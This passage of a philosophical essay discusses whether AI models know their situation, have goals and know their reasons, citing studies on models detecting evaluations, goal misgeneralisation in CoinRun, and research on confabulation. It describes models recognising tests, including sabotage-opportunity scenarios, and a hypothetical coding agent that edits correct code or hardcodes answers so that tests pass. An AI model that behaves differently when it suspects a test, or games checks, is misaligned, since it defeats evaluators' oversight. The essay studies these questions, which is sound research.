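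If models rely on style, they should do worse when researchers copy the style of real use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tried this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with records of the institute's staff using the coding agent Claude Code. They summarised the tasks and gave them to agents in a simulated setting, where another model played the user and made up the results of the agents' tool calls. They then showed three Claude models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance.

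The same models did much better when the simulated tasks gave an agent the chance to sabotage AI safety research. In their explanations, they often cited the tasks' sensitivity and high stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness driven by the environment, such as fake-looking tool results, from awareness driven by the task. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable because few people have yet given a model such work for real, and a model that knows this has good reason to be suspicious.

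Models also said, without being asked, that the situation might be a test. In the sabotage scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, did the task anyway, and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

OpenAI took the idea further in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 then classified full transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In its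 reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The rate at which GPT-5.2 judged simulated conversations to be tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, so it can't have been above about 14%. This is reassuring for OpenAI, which wants its tests to predict behaviour in real use. But every simulated conversation was a test, and GPT-5.2 mistook at least 86% of them for real use. It recognised traditional tests almost perfectly because they looked like tests.

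Coding sessions are harder to imitate, because an agent's commands depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had one model simulate the results of those commands, then showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, the second model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, past tool results and read-only network services.

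### A signal inside the network

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked in the activations of six open models for a distinction between talking to a real user and being evaluated. To find a direction for this distinction, they compared 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the direction to separate real chat messages from the questions of a published honesty test. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 for every model, but at some layers it fell below chance.

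The models seldom put the distinction into words. In at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions, a separate model that scored the text found no sign that the writer suspected a test. The internal signal also did little to predict which answers would mention one. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction could produce. (Whether models can observe and report their internal states at all is a separate problem.)

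Heidari and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" end of the direction. In the models they tried, this increased talk of being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction influences what models write. It is less clear what the direction represents. Because researchers found it by comparing prompts about users with prompts about evaluators, pushing along it may simply make models more likely to write about evaluators. The signal was already present in models that had only been pretrained, so at least part of it probably comes from differences between kinds of text.

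### Is recognising a style the same as knowing one's situation?

People also recognise situations by how they look. A student who walks into a hall with rows of separate desks knows that she is about to sit an exam, and we count this as knowledge even though she inferred it from the desks. So a model's reliance on style does not by itself show that it lacks knowledge. The important test is whether the model would still identify its situation correctly if the style suggested a different one.

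GPT-5.2 does badly by this standard when it says that a conversation is real. It would usually say the same if OpenAI were simulating the conversation, so it can't reliably tell the difference. It has a better claim to know that an exam-style question comes from a test, although a teenager's homework question can look the same.

Knowing that a conversation is a test is also different from knowing that you are the one being tested. GPT-5.2 classified transcripts in a fresh session, much as Perry could have watched a stranger trail sugar. A model might label every transcript correctly without connecting the labels to its own current task. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by loading a session into a model as its own history and then asking whether the session had been a test. But the question itself raises that possibility, so the answer does not show what the model would have thought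 about the session without being asked.

An experiment could test whether the billing agent knows its situation or only recognises the style of a test. Researchers would give some agents a tidy, exam-like repository connected to the payment service, with a safeguard to block actual charges, and others a messy, realistic one that is disconnected. A log file in each repository would show whether it is connected, and no one would mention tests. An agent that only recognises styles would treat the tidy repository as a test, while one that knows its situation would rely on the log and ask permission before running a command that charges customers.

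EvalDetectBench cites earlier studies in which altering an internal signal like the one in Heidari and colleagues' study changed how models behaved on safety tests. This is evidence that models use the signal, but it does not show whether the signal depends on the situation or only on the style.

### How much should two clues count?

How much a clue should change an agent's belief about whether it is being tested depends on how common tests are. AUROC does not reflect this, because it is based on comparing one test with one real session, regardless of how common each is.

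Suppose the billing agent knows that 99 of every 100 sessions that start a certain way are tests. This is a fact about the world, and Lewis's gods know all such facts. To apply it to itself, the agent must add that its current session started that way and that nothing so far distinguishes it from the others. The odds that it is in a test are then 99 to 1.

Now it notices two things. The payment service answers with a properly formed transaction number, and the repository contains six years of changes by people who bicker in the comments. Suppose each clue is ten times likelier in real use than in a test, and that the clues are independent, meaning that among tests, and also among real sessions, seeing one makes the other no likelier. Each clue then divides the odds of a test by ten:

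99/1 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 99/100

The probability that the session is a test is 99/199, or just under 50%. Counting sessions gives the same answer. Of 10,000 sessions, 9,900 are tests and 100 are real. If each clue appears in half of the real sessions and one in twenty tests, both clues appear in 25 real sessions and about 25 tests.

After only one clue, the probability of a test would still be 91%. It would stay near 91% after both clues if they usually appear together, as they would if researchers tended to copy a company's whole repository along with its recorded payments. If the researchers' simulations were as convincing as the best of OpenAI's, the clues would be about as common in tests as in real use, and the odds of a test would stay close to 99 to 1. The agent therefore needs information about how realistic tests have become, as well as how many there are.

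A model that thinks it is probably in a test should not act as if it were certain. At even odds, it has a strong reason to ask the engineer before running a command that charges customers. The reason is nearly as strong when the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of a test, because asking does little harm in a test, while an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulated one could charge thousands of people twice.

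## Does a machine have goals of its own?

Knowing that a billing system is live affects what an agent does only if the agent also has some aim. When people say that the coding agent "wants" the tests to pass, they may mean only that it behaves as if it had that goal, editing the code until no test fails. They may mean that the agent internally represents passing tests as the outcome to reach, and that this representation guides its edits. Or they may mean that the goal is the agent's own, as an engineer's wish to do honest work is her own but her company's sales target may not be.

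A thermostat set to 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted the room at 20. Its setting represents that goal in a limited sense, because turning the dial changes the temperature it holds. But the thermostat contains no information about what the heating does, and few people think it cares how warm the room is.

A conventional chess program represents its goal much more fully, through its rule for identifying checkmate and its scores for other positions. If a programmer reversed the scores, its search would look for ways to lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI, dismissed the question of whether Stockfish, a leading chess program, wants to win: "That's between you and your dictionary." The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* replies that whether machines want things affects what we should expect them to do.

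Within a chess game, Yudkowsky and Soares seem right, since Stockfish's scores and search, whatever we call them, predict its moves. Outside the game, the word "want" can mislead. A person who badly wanted to win might distract her opponent or stop someone from unplugging the clock. Stockfish will do neither, because its search covers only moves on the board. But this difference comes from what the program represents and gives no reason to bring in consciousness.

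The coding agent behaves as if it had a goal. Its input contains the engineer's request, and its chain of thought may include the words "I need to make the failing test pass". Those words could guide its edits, or the model might have made the same edits without them. An essay in e-flux (2026) argues, in discussing early theories of neural networks, that a network can tend towards a condition without representing it as a reason for acting.

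### The intentional stance

Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. He called this treatment the intentional stance. Someone who takes it works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. He distinguished it from the physical stance, which applies the laws of physics to the system's parts, and the design stance, which assumes that the system will work as its designer intended. An opponent can use the intentional stance to predict that a chess computer will take an undefended queen, but nobody could beat the computer by calculating the currents in its circuits.

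Critics object that this makes goals too easy to attribute. Dennett himself gave the example of a lectern, which could be described as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, because its behaviour always fits that description. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the similar case of a rock that happens to be just the right size to block a pipe. The rock does exactly what something that wanted to stop the water would do.

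Dennett replied that attributing desires to a lectern doesn't improve anyone's predictions, because we already knew it would stay where it was. Attributing them to a chess computer improves predictions enormously. Attributing them to a thermostat helps a little, and Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case at one end of a scale with no sharp dividing line.

Orseau and colleagues turned a similar idea into a measure in 2018. They count a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of a goal. For example, "plays to win" and the rules of chess can replace much of a long list of moves. Kenton and colleagues see two problems. A system that only ever chooses between left and right already has a very short description, so a goal can't shorten it. The measure also depends only on what a system actually does, so it may still count the rock as an agent.

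### What the mouse would do if the cheese moved

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would not change its size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are therefore:

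going right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

going left: (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30

If turning right leads to cheese 70% of the time, a mouse that wants cheese should turn right. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would get the cheese just as often, so we can't tell from a mouse's success whether it is pursuing anything.

Suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability only 0.25. Choosing right then succeeds with probability (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1), or 0.30, and choosing left succeeds with probability 0.70. After enough trials to learn about the ice, a real mouse will start going left, but the clockwork mouse will keep turning right. Moving the cheese to the left would distinguish the two mice in the same way.

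The criterion excludes the thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will respond to a cold room by making it colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most game-playing networks. Once training ends, the network's weights stay fixed and it can't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different network for a different game. If knights began to move differently, a chess program would keep playing by the old rules unless a programmer updated it.

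A coding agent's weights are also fixed, but it can adapt within a session because the harness adds new information to its input. Suppose the command that used to run the tests now deletes them, and a file in the repository records the change. If the agent reads the file and stops using the command, it has changed its behaviour because the effects of its action changed. It therefore meets the criterion in this case without help from its training process.

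*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method's result depends on how a researcher draws the causal model. Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as which way the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule by which it chooses. But they don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. In the same situation, the method finds an agent if the researcher includes mechanism variables but not if she leaves them out. This is a serious fault in a procedure for discovering agents automatically, but it does less damage to the underlying idea, because a researcher can still move the cheese and watch how the mouse responds.

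Even if a mouse passes the test, this shows only that its behaviour depends on consequences. The mouse might represent cheese as a goal, or it might repeat whichever turn has recently led to food.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what trained agents pursue by moving the object they had been rewarded for reaching. They used the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching it earned the only reward and ended the level. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

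Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The reward was correct, because the system had only ever earned it by getting the coin.

Researchers have tried to distinguish a machine that pursues the wrong goal from one that is simply incompetent by testing whether some goal explains its movements better than a fixed routine does. In a small grid, one program went to the place where its target had been during training, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. Another program had memorised a path and got stuck when it started somewhere new, and the method gave only a 7% probability that it was pursuing a goal.

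Success rates alone can hide the failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin on 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it on 55.50%, because a character crossing the level often runs into the coin. The difference is weak evidence that the standard agent was trying to find the coin, since it may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

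Langosco and colleagues found evidence that the agent's goal was more complicated than reaching the end of the level. Their training method uses an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward lies ahead and so guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

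The critic's estimates are a poor guide to the agent's goal, because the critic does not help choose moves after training. The agent's behaviour is best described as if it wanted to go right, but its network may not represent a destination or any other goal. It could have learned only to move right and jump when something is in the way, much as the clockwork mouse turns right.

Behaviour can also fail to settle what a machine's goal is. In another of the researchers' games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. After training in mazes where keys were scarce, the agents kept collecting keys in mazes that had far more than they could use. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. Training had never required the agents to distinguish keys from pictures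 of keys, so their behaviour did not support a description as exact as "collect keys".

Agents were much more likely to learn the intended goal when their training was varied. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level could later find it anywhere in a level. This is much stronger evidence that those agents were pursuing the coin.

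The billing agent's goal may be to pass the tests rather than to repair the program. If the tests in its training caught every fault, the two goals always earned the same reward. An engineer could distinguish them by asking for a correct repair and including a test that expects the wrong date. An agent that makes the repair and reports the bad test behaves as if its goal were to repair the program. If it changes correct code to satisfy the test, "pass the tests" better describes its goal.

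### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A coding agent does far more than run to the right, and some philosophers think this is enough for it to have a psychology. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think there is quite strong evidence, including the Othello experiments, that models represent the world. But a system could contain many representations and still act too haphazardly for any goal to explain what it does, so they also ask whether models have stable dispositions to act.

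Interpretationism, a view associated with Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. An action reveals a desire only given some belief, so an interpreter has to attribute the two together. If the billing agent edits the archived file, it may want to repair the live program and believe that the file is the live program, or it may want to change the archive.

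Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the split. Mei and colleagues found that an early ChatGPT model tended to offer more if it had already played as the responder. GPT-4's offers did not change in this way, but it asked for less as the responder after it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take such behaviour to suggest that models can navigate situations involving other agents. The behaviour is weak evidence of a desire, since a model could be reproducing how people write after they have seen both sides of a bargain.

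They find coding agents more striking. These systems divide a task into smaller ones, write a plan, follow it, run tests and change their approach when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a function is faulty, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to edit a certain line next. Describing the agent this way makes sense of dozens of steps that would otherwise look unrelated.

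Goldstein and Levinstein consider several objections to this reading. The user sets the agent's goals. Each session starts without memories of earlier ones, so the agent doesn't build up beliefs over time as people do. Millière has argued that current alignment training produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, rather than real deliberation about what to do. An agent's apparent goals could then be a mix of influences from its training, its operator's instructions and the user's request.

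The lack of memory seems the least troubling of these, because a person who remembers nothing of yesterday can still want lunch. Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat, because a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. One reply they suggest is that each session creates a separate agent, so that a session playing chess has the goal of winning and no interest in the poem that another session is writing. This fits well with Chalmers's view that users talk to a thread. But this reply does not help if the goals change within a session whenever someone rephrases a request.

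The other reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the varied behaviour. This risks making goals too easy to attribute again, since almost any polite output could count as an attempt to please. It would become a serious hypothesis if it ruled out some behaviour. For example, it should predict that an agent will not mention a fault in a design the user is proud of, at least when the user is unlikely to discover the fault.

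Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a desire requires an internal state with the right role in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this view will be easier to apply because researchers can inspect everything inside a network. They leave open whether language models have robust dispositions to act. Their caution is sensible for models in general, but the case for attributing a goal to a model within one long, successful coding session is much stronger than the case for attributing one to the thermostat or the agent that ran through the wall.

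### Are a machine's goals only its makers' goals?

The point that users set an agent's goals leads to a more sweeping argument, which denies that any machine could have goals of its own:

1. Whatever a machine pursues, it pursues because its makers or users set it to do so.
2. A goal that a system has only because someone else set it belongs to whoever set it.
3. Therefore, a machine's goals belong to its makers or users.

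The reasoning resembles the claim that a map is about Paris only because people made and used it that way.

CoinRun casts doubt on the first premise. Langosco and colleagues caused the agent to run to the right, since they designed its training. But they trained it to collect coins, and none of them wanted it to run through a wall. If the agent had a goal at all, the goal wasn't theirs. A defender of the argument can call running past the coin a malfunction, but that is hard to reconcile with how skilfully the agent avoided obstacles on the way.

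The usual reply to the second premise is that evolution set our goals. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution favours reproduction, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. A desire for food doesn't belong to natural selection just because natural selection produced it.

A defender can answer that evolution has no wishes, so people can't have borrowed theirs from it, whereas a machine's makers do have wishes. But other people set some of our goals too. Parents may deliberately raise a daughter to love music, and in time the love becomes her own, even though she would not have had it without their plan.

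Dennett made a similar point in 1987 with a story about someone who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century. She has herself frozen inside a robot, which must find energy and avoid danger for four hundred years. She can't foresee what it will face, so she gives it the ability to form new plans. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are only borrowed from her, because she built it to protect her, then our goals are only borrowed too, because natural selection built our bodies to preserve genes.

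These cases show that the second premise is false as it stands, since where a goal came from does not settle whose it is. But they don't show that the coding agent owns its goals, because the daughter differs from the agent in other ways. She would be sad to lose music, and she can ask herself whether it deserves so much of her time.

### Having something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He meant that a person's understanding depends on things mattering to her. If the billing program charges customers twice, the engineer may be embarrassed, lose her job or feel sorry for the customers, but the coding agent's session ends the same way whether or not anyone pays twice.

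In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts reckoning with judgment. Reckoning is calculation, including the very powerful kind that trained networks do. Judgment requires a commitment to the world itself. Someone who judges takes responsibility for getting things right and cares whether things are as she represents them. On this view, a chess program reckons superbly but isn't committed to anything beyond its representation of the board.

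"Caring" can mean at least two things here. If it is a feeling, whether a machine cares depends on whether it is conscious, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. Researchers can, however, test for caring as a pattern of conduct. Suppose all the billing tests have passed, and the agent then comes across a record, which nobody asked it to check, showing that a customer who joined on 31 March would still pay twice. If the agent reopens the task even when this interferes with its other instructions, and does the same when the evidence appears in an unfamiliar form, it shows part of what we expect from someone who cares about the customers.

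Haugeland and Smith would presumably say that this is still not enough, because nothing can go well or badly for the agent. That may be true, but caring about customers doesn't obviously require having something to lose. A retired engineer might care about a billing error that cannot affect her. However, other things have mattered to her during her life, and that may not be true of the agent.

Alva Noë goes further in *Rage against the machine*, claiming that computers don't do anything, not even compute, and that to think is to resist. The coding agent does plenty in the ordinary sense, since it changes files that people rely on, so Noë must mean something more by "do". His case depends on showing why a machine could never meet that higher standard. An agent can refuse a request, which looks like resistance, but someone may have trained it to refuse.

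### Asking whether a goal is worth having

The philosopher Sasha Mudd argued in a 2026 essay in *Aeon* that intelligence is more than optimisation, which is the search for better ways to reach a given goal. Science and Culture Today's *The Exceptional Place of Human Reason* (2026) quotes the essay at length. Mudd traces the disagreement to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", so we can use it to work out how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want. In Mudd's account of Kant, we can also use reason to judge whether an end is worthy of us, whether we can justify it, and whether pursuing it means treating other people as mere tools.

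She adds that a rational being can act for the sake of a future it has imagined and proposed for itself, even if nothing like it has ever existed. A chess program, too, represents positions that have never occurred and acts to bring them about, but it does not set itself the goal of winning and has no way to question that goal.

In *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) disagrees with Mudd's conclusion and notes that she leaves out Hume's moral sense. The omission matters because Hume thought that people approve and disapprove of ends through feeling. A follower of Hume could agree with Mudd that the engineer can judge her company's goals and the chess program can't judge its own, but would say this is because the program lacks the relevant feelings. That is close to Haugeland's complaint.

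Another essay in Aeon draws a more hopeful lesson from Kant and his successor Hegel. It accepts that freedom makes people unique, but suggests that by breaking freedom into its parts we might understand it well enough to recreate it in a machine.

One part might be the test Mudd mentions, whether a person can will an end without contradiction. Suppose an agent writes the expected answer into the billing code so the engineer will accept its work. If agents did this whenever it was easier than a repair, engineers would stop trusting passing tests and the trick would no longer work, so the plan fails Kant's test. A language model could easily write out this reasoning, but it is much less clear that the reasoning would change what the model does.

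Researchers could find out by extending the idea behind the mouse and the cheese from means to ends. They would give the agent a sound objection to its assigned task in some sessions, and in others an equally confident objection that rests on a false claim about the files, which the agent could check. An agent that gives up the task only when the objection is sound would be responding to reasons about its ends. If Millière is right that training produces shallow tendencies, the agent will more often yield to whatever sounds firm or familiar.

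Mudd could still say that an agent that passed was judging by standards it got from its training. But the engineer got many of her standards from her upbringing, and Kant's claim that reason can supply standards by itself is disputed even for people.

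## What is it to know why one acts, and how well do people know it?

Even a person with goals of her own can be wrong about why she did something. Suppose the engineer rejects the billing agent's edit because she thinks it will make the program slow. The edit would fail in leap years, which is a good reason to reject it, but she hasn't noticed this. She has also missed lunch, and if she had eaten, she would have accepted the edit despite her worry about speed.

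The failure in leap years is a justifying reason, a fact that counts in favour of rejecting the edit. The slowness is her motivating reason, the consideration she acted on. Her hunger is a cause that helps explain the rejection, although she did not count it against the edit.

A motivating reason can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so nothing justifies the killing. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, while the facts that explain the killing include his jealousy and his belief that she has been unfaithful.

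The difference between "she was unfaithful" and "he believed she was unfaithful" matters because people who are deciding what to do normally think about the world and not about their own beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could be a good reason, and the reason to take an umbrella is the rain, not the belief that it is raining. Sometimes, though, the belief itself is the reason. A man who finds himself believing that strangers follow him everywhere may see a doctor because he believes it. If his reason were that strangers were following him, he would call the police.

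### The man at the pump

People who do something on purpose usually know that they are doing it. Anscombe (1957) made this central to her account of action in *Intention*. In a passage that Frey (2023) quotes, she describes intentional actions as those "to which a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application". In this sense, the question is a request for a reason for acting. It doesn't apply if the person can truly say, "I didn't know I was doing that," but it still applies if she answers, "For no particular reason," as someone doodling might. Anscombe thought, though, that there would be no such question if people never had any other answer.

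Her main example is a man working a pump that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has poisoned the source and told him so, and he wants the people in the house dead. He is moving his arm up and down to pump, pumping to fill the house's water tank, and filling the tank to poison the people who live there. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that asking why someone acts reveals an order among the true descriptions of the action. Other true descriptions have no place in that order. The man's arm also casts a shadow on some rocks, and the pump clicks in a rhythm, but if someone asked why he was tapping out that rhythm, he would say that he hadn't noticed it.

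Anscombe also holds that if the man agrees that pumping won't poison anyone and carries on pumping, poisoning people can't be his further purpose in pumping. By the same condition, if a coding agent says it is changing a line to correct the renewal dates, accepts that the line has no effect on them, and changes it anyway, correcting the dates couldn't be its purpose.

The man doesn't find out that he is pumping by watching his arm. Anscombe compared this kind of knowledge to a shopping list. If a detective follows a shopper and writes down what he buys, any difference between the detective's list and the basket is a mistake in the list. If the shopper has butter on his own list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe allowed that people also use their eyes, but she called observation "merely an aid, as the eyes are an aid in writing" (quoted in Haddock, *Knowledge Aided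 by Observation*).

It is less clear how the man could know without looking that he is filling the tank, since the pipe may have burst. The philosopher John McDowell, whom Ozaltun quotes, insists that a person knows what she is doing only if it is really happening. If the pipe has burst, the man knows at most that he is working the pump. Likewise, an agent that writes "I am correcting the customers' renewal dates" while editing the archived copy of a file doesn't know that it is correcting the dates.

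Donald Davidson thought people can even do something intentionally without knowing they are doing it. In his example, a man writes on a pad with carbon paper between the sheets, pressing hard to make ten legible copies. He may doubt that the mark is reaching the tenth sheet, but if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally. This seems right, but it only weakens Anscombe's claim. The man still knows that he is writing and what he is trying to do, so it remains plausible that anyone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing under some description.

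### Must a reason be a cause?

Suppose the man at the pump wants the householders dead and also wants his wages. Either desire would give him a reason to pump. He may still be pumping only for the money, and if so, something must make it true that this is his reason.

Davidson argued in 1963 that the difference is causal. Many philosophers of the time held that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, not by causing it. Davidson replied that both of the man's reasons make sense of his pumping, so this can't distinguish the one he acted on. Unless someone offers a better account of the word "because", the reason he acted on must be the one that caused him to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson took this cause to be a pair of mental states: a desire or other favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind.

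Davidson himself raised the best-known difficulty ten years later. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought makes him so nervous that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, and they would make sense of it as a deliberate act, but he didn't let go intentionally.

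Davidson concluded that a reason must cause an action "in the right way", and doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is. One suggestion is that the desire and belief must keep guiding the movement. A climber who meant to drop the other man would have shaken the rope free if it had caught on his glove, while the nervous climber would have grabbed it. This handles the original case, but philosophers have invented others in which the guidance comes from outside, for example from a brain scientist with electrodes. The climber case is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define acting for a reason as being caused to act by it, but not for Davidson's argument about the pump, which requires only that the reason be a cause, not that every such cause produce an intentional act.

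Anscombe would have denied that "I'm doing it for the wages" is even partly a claim about causes. If Davidson is right that it is, people may be mistaken about it as they are about other causes, and it isn't obvious that acting for a reason gives anyone special knowledge of what caused the action.

### Learning one's own mind by considering the world

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that people often answer questions about their own minds without examining their minds. A woman asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers armies, alliances and governments, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to the world it concerns.

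Richard Moran explained in 2001 why the method works. The woman makes up her mind by weighing the evidence, and her answer is true because she has just settled what she believes. Intentions can work the same way. The engineer can find out whether she intends to release the program tonight by considering whether to release it, and while she is still deciding, her reasons are whatever she finds in favour of releasing it.

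The method fails when a person's attitudes don't follow her judgement. Moran describes someone whose psychoanalyst convinces her that she feels betrayed by her brother, though when she thinks about him, she finds nothing he did wrong. She may have good evidence that she feels betrayed, but it is the kind of evidence another person could have about her.

This method also fails for past actions. If a colleague asks the engineer the next day why she rejected the edit, she may look at it again, see that it fails in leap years and sincerely give that as her reason. Looking at the edit shows her what counts against it, but she has to remember which consideration she acted on. Nor can looking at it reveal whether the missed lunch influenced her. An agent that reads its finished edit before writing its closing message could make the same mistake.

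### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no.

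Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by applying general theories about what influences a choice. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. This is good evidence for the proposal, since those students had no experience of the effect to report.

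The studies don't show how often people are wrong about themselves in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected mistakes, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too.

Experiments that compare groups also don't establish which individuals were mistaken. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean" with "moon", for example, made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Averaged over eight such cues, the share giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. But about half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway, so they were not mistaken in leaving out the word pairs.

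*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. It argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, so people's ignorance of the causes is little evidence of whether they can introspect on the deciding. A shopper may have chosen a pair because it looked finer to her, without knowing that it looked finer because of where it lay. She would then be right about her motivating reason but unaware of one cause of her choice. She may also have thought of the fineness only when the interviewer asked. Her answer would sound the same in both cases, so the study can't distinguish them.

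### A shovel for the chicken shed

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half produces speech, controls the right hand and receives what they see to the right of where they are looking. The right half controls the left hand and receives what they see to the left.

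In 1978 Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described an experiment with a teenage patient known as P.S. They briefly showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had to explain the shovel without having seen the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for whatever a person does.

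P.S. seems to be a clear case of confabulation, because his account was false and apparently sincere. However, such results come from a handful of people with a long history of epilepsy and major brain surgery. The half of his brain that spoke had not chosen the shovel and could not find out about the snow, so he was in some ways like someone explaining another person's gesture. In an intact brain, the two halves constantly exchange information. The case proves that someone can invent a reason fluently without any sense of guessing, but ordinary explanations may come about differently.

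### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, wanted to compare ordinary explanations with ones that had to be false. They showed 80 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and gave them four seconds to choose the more attractive face. They asked each person to explain six of these choices. For three of the six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected.

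People detected only 27.5% of the swaps. In most of the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected, an effect the researchers call choice blindness. In an earlier version of the experiment, some people cited features that only the rejected face had, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped faces with 228 explanations of real choices, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences.

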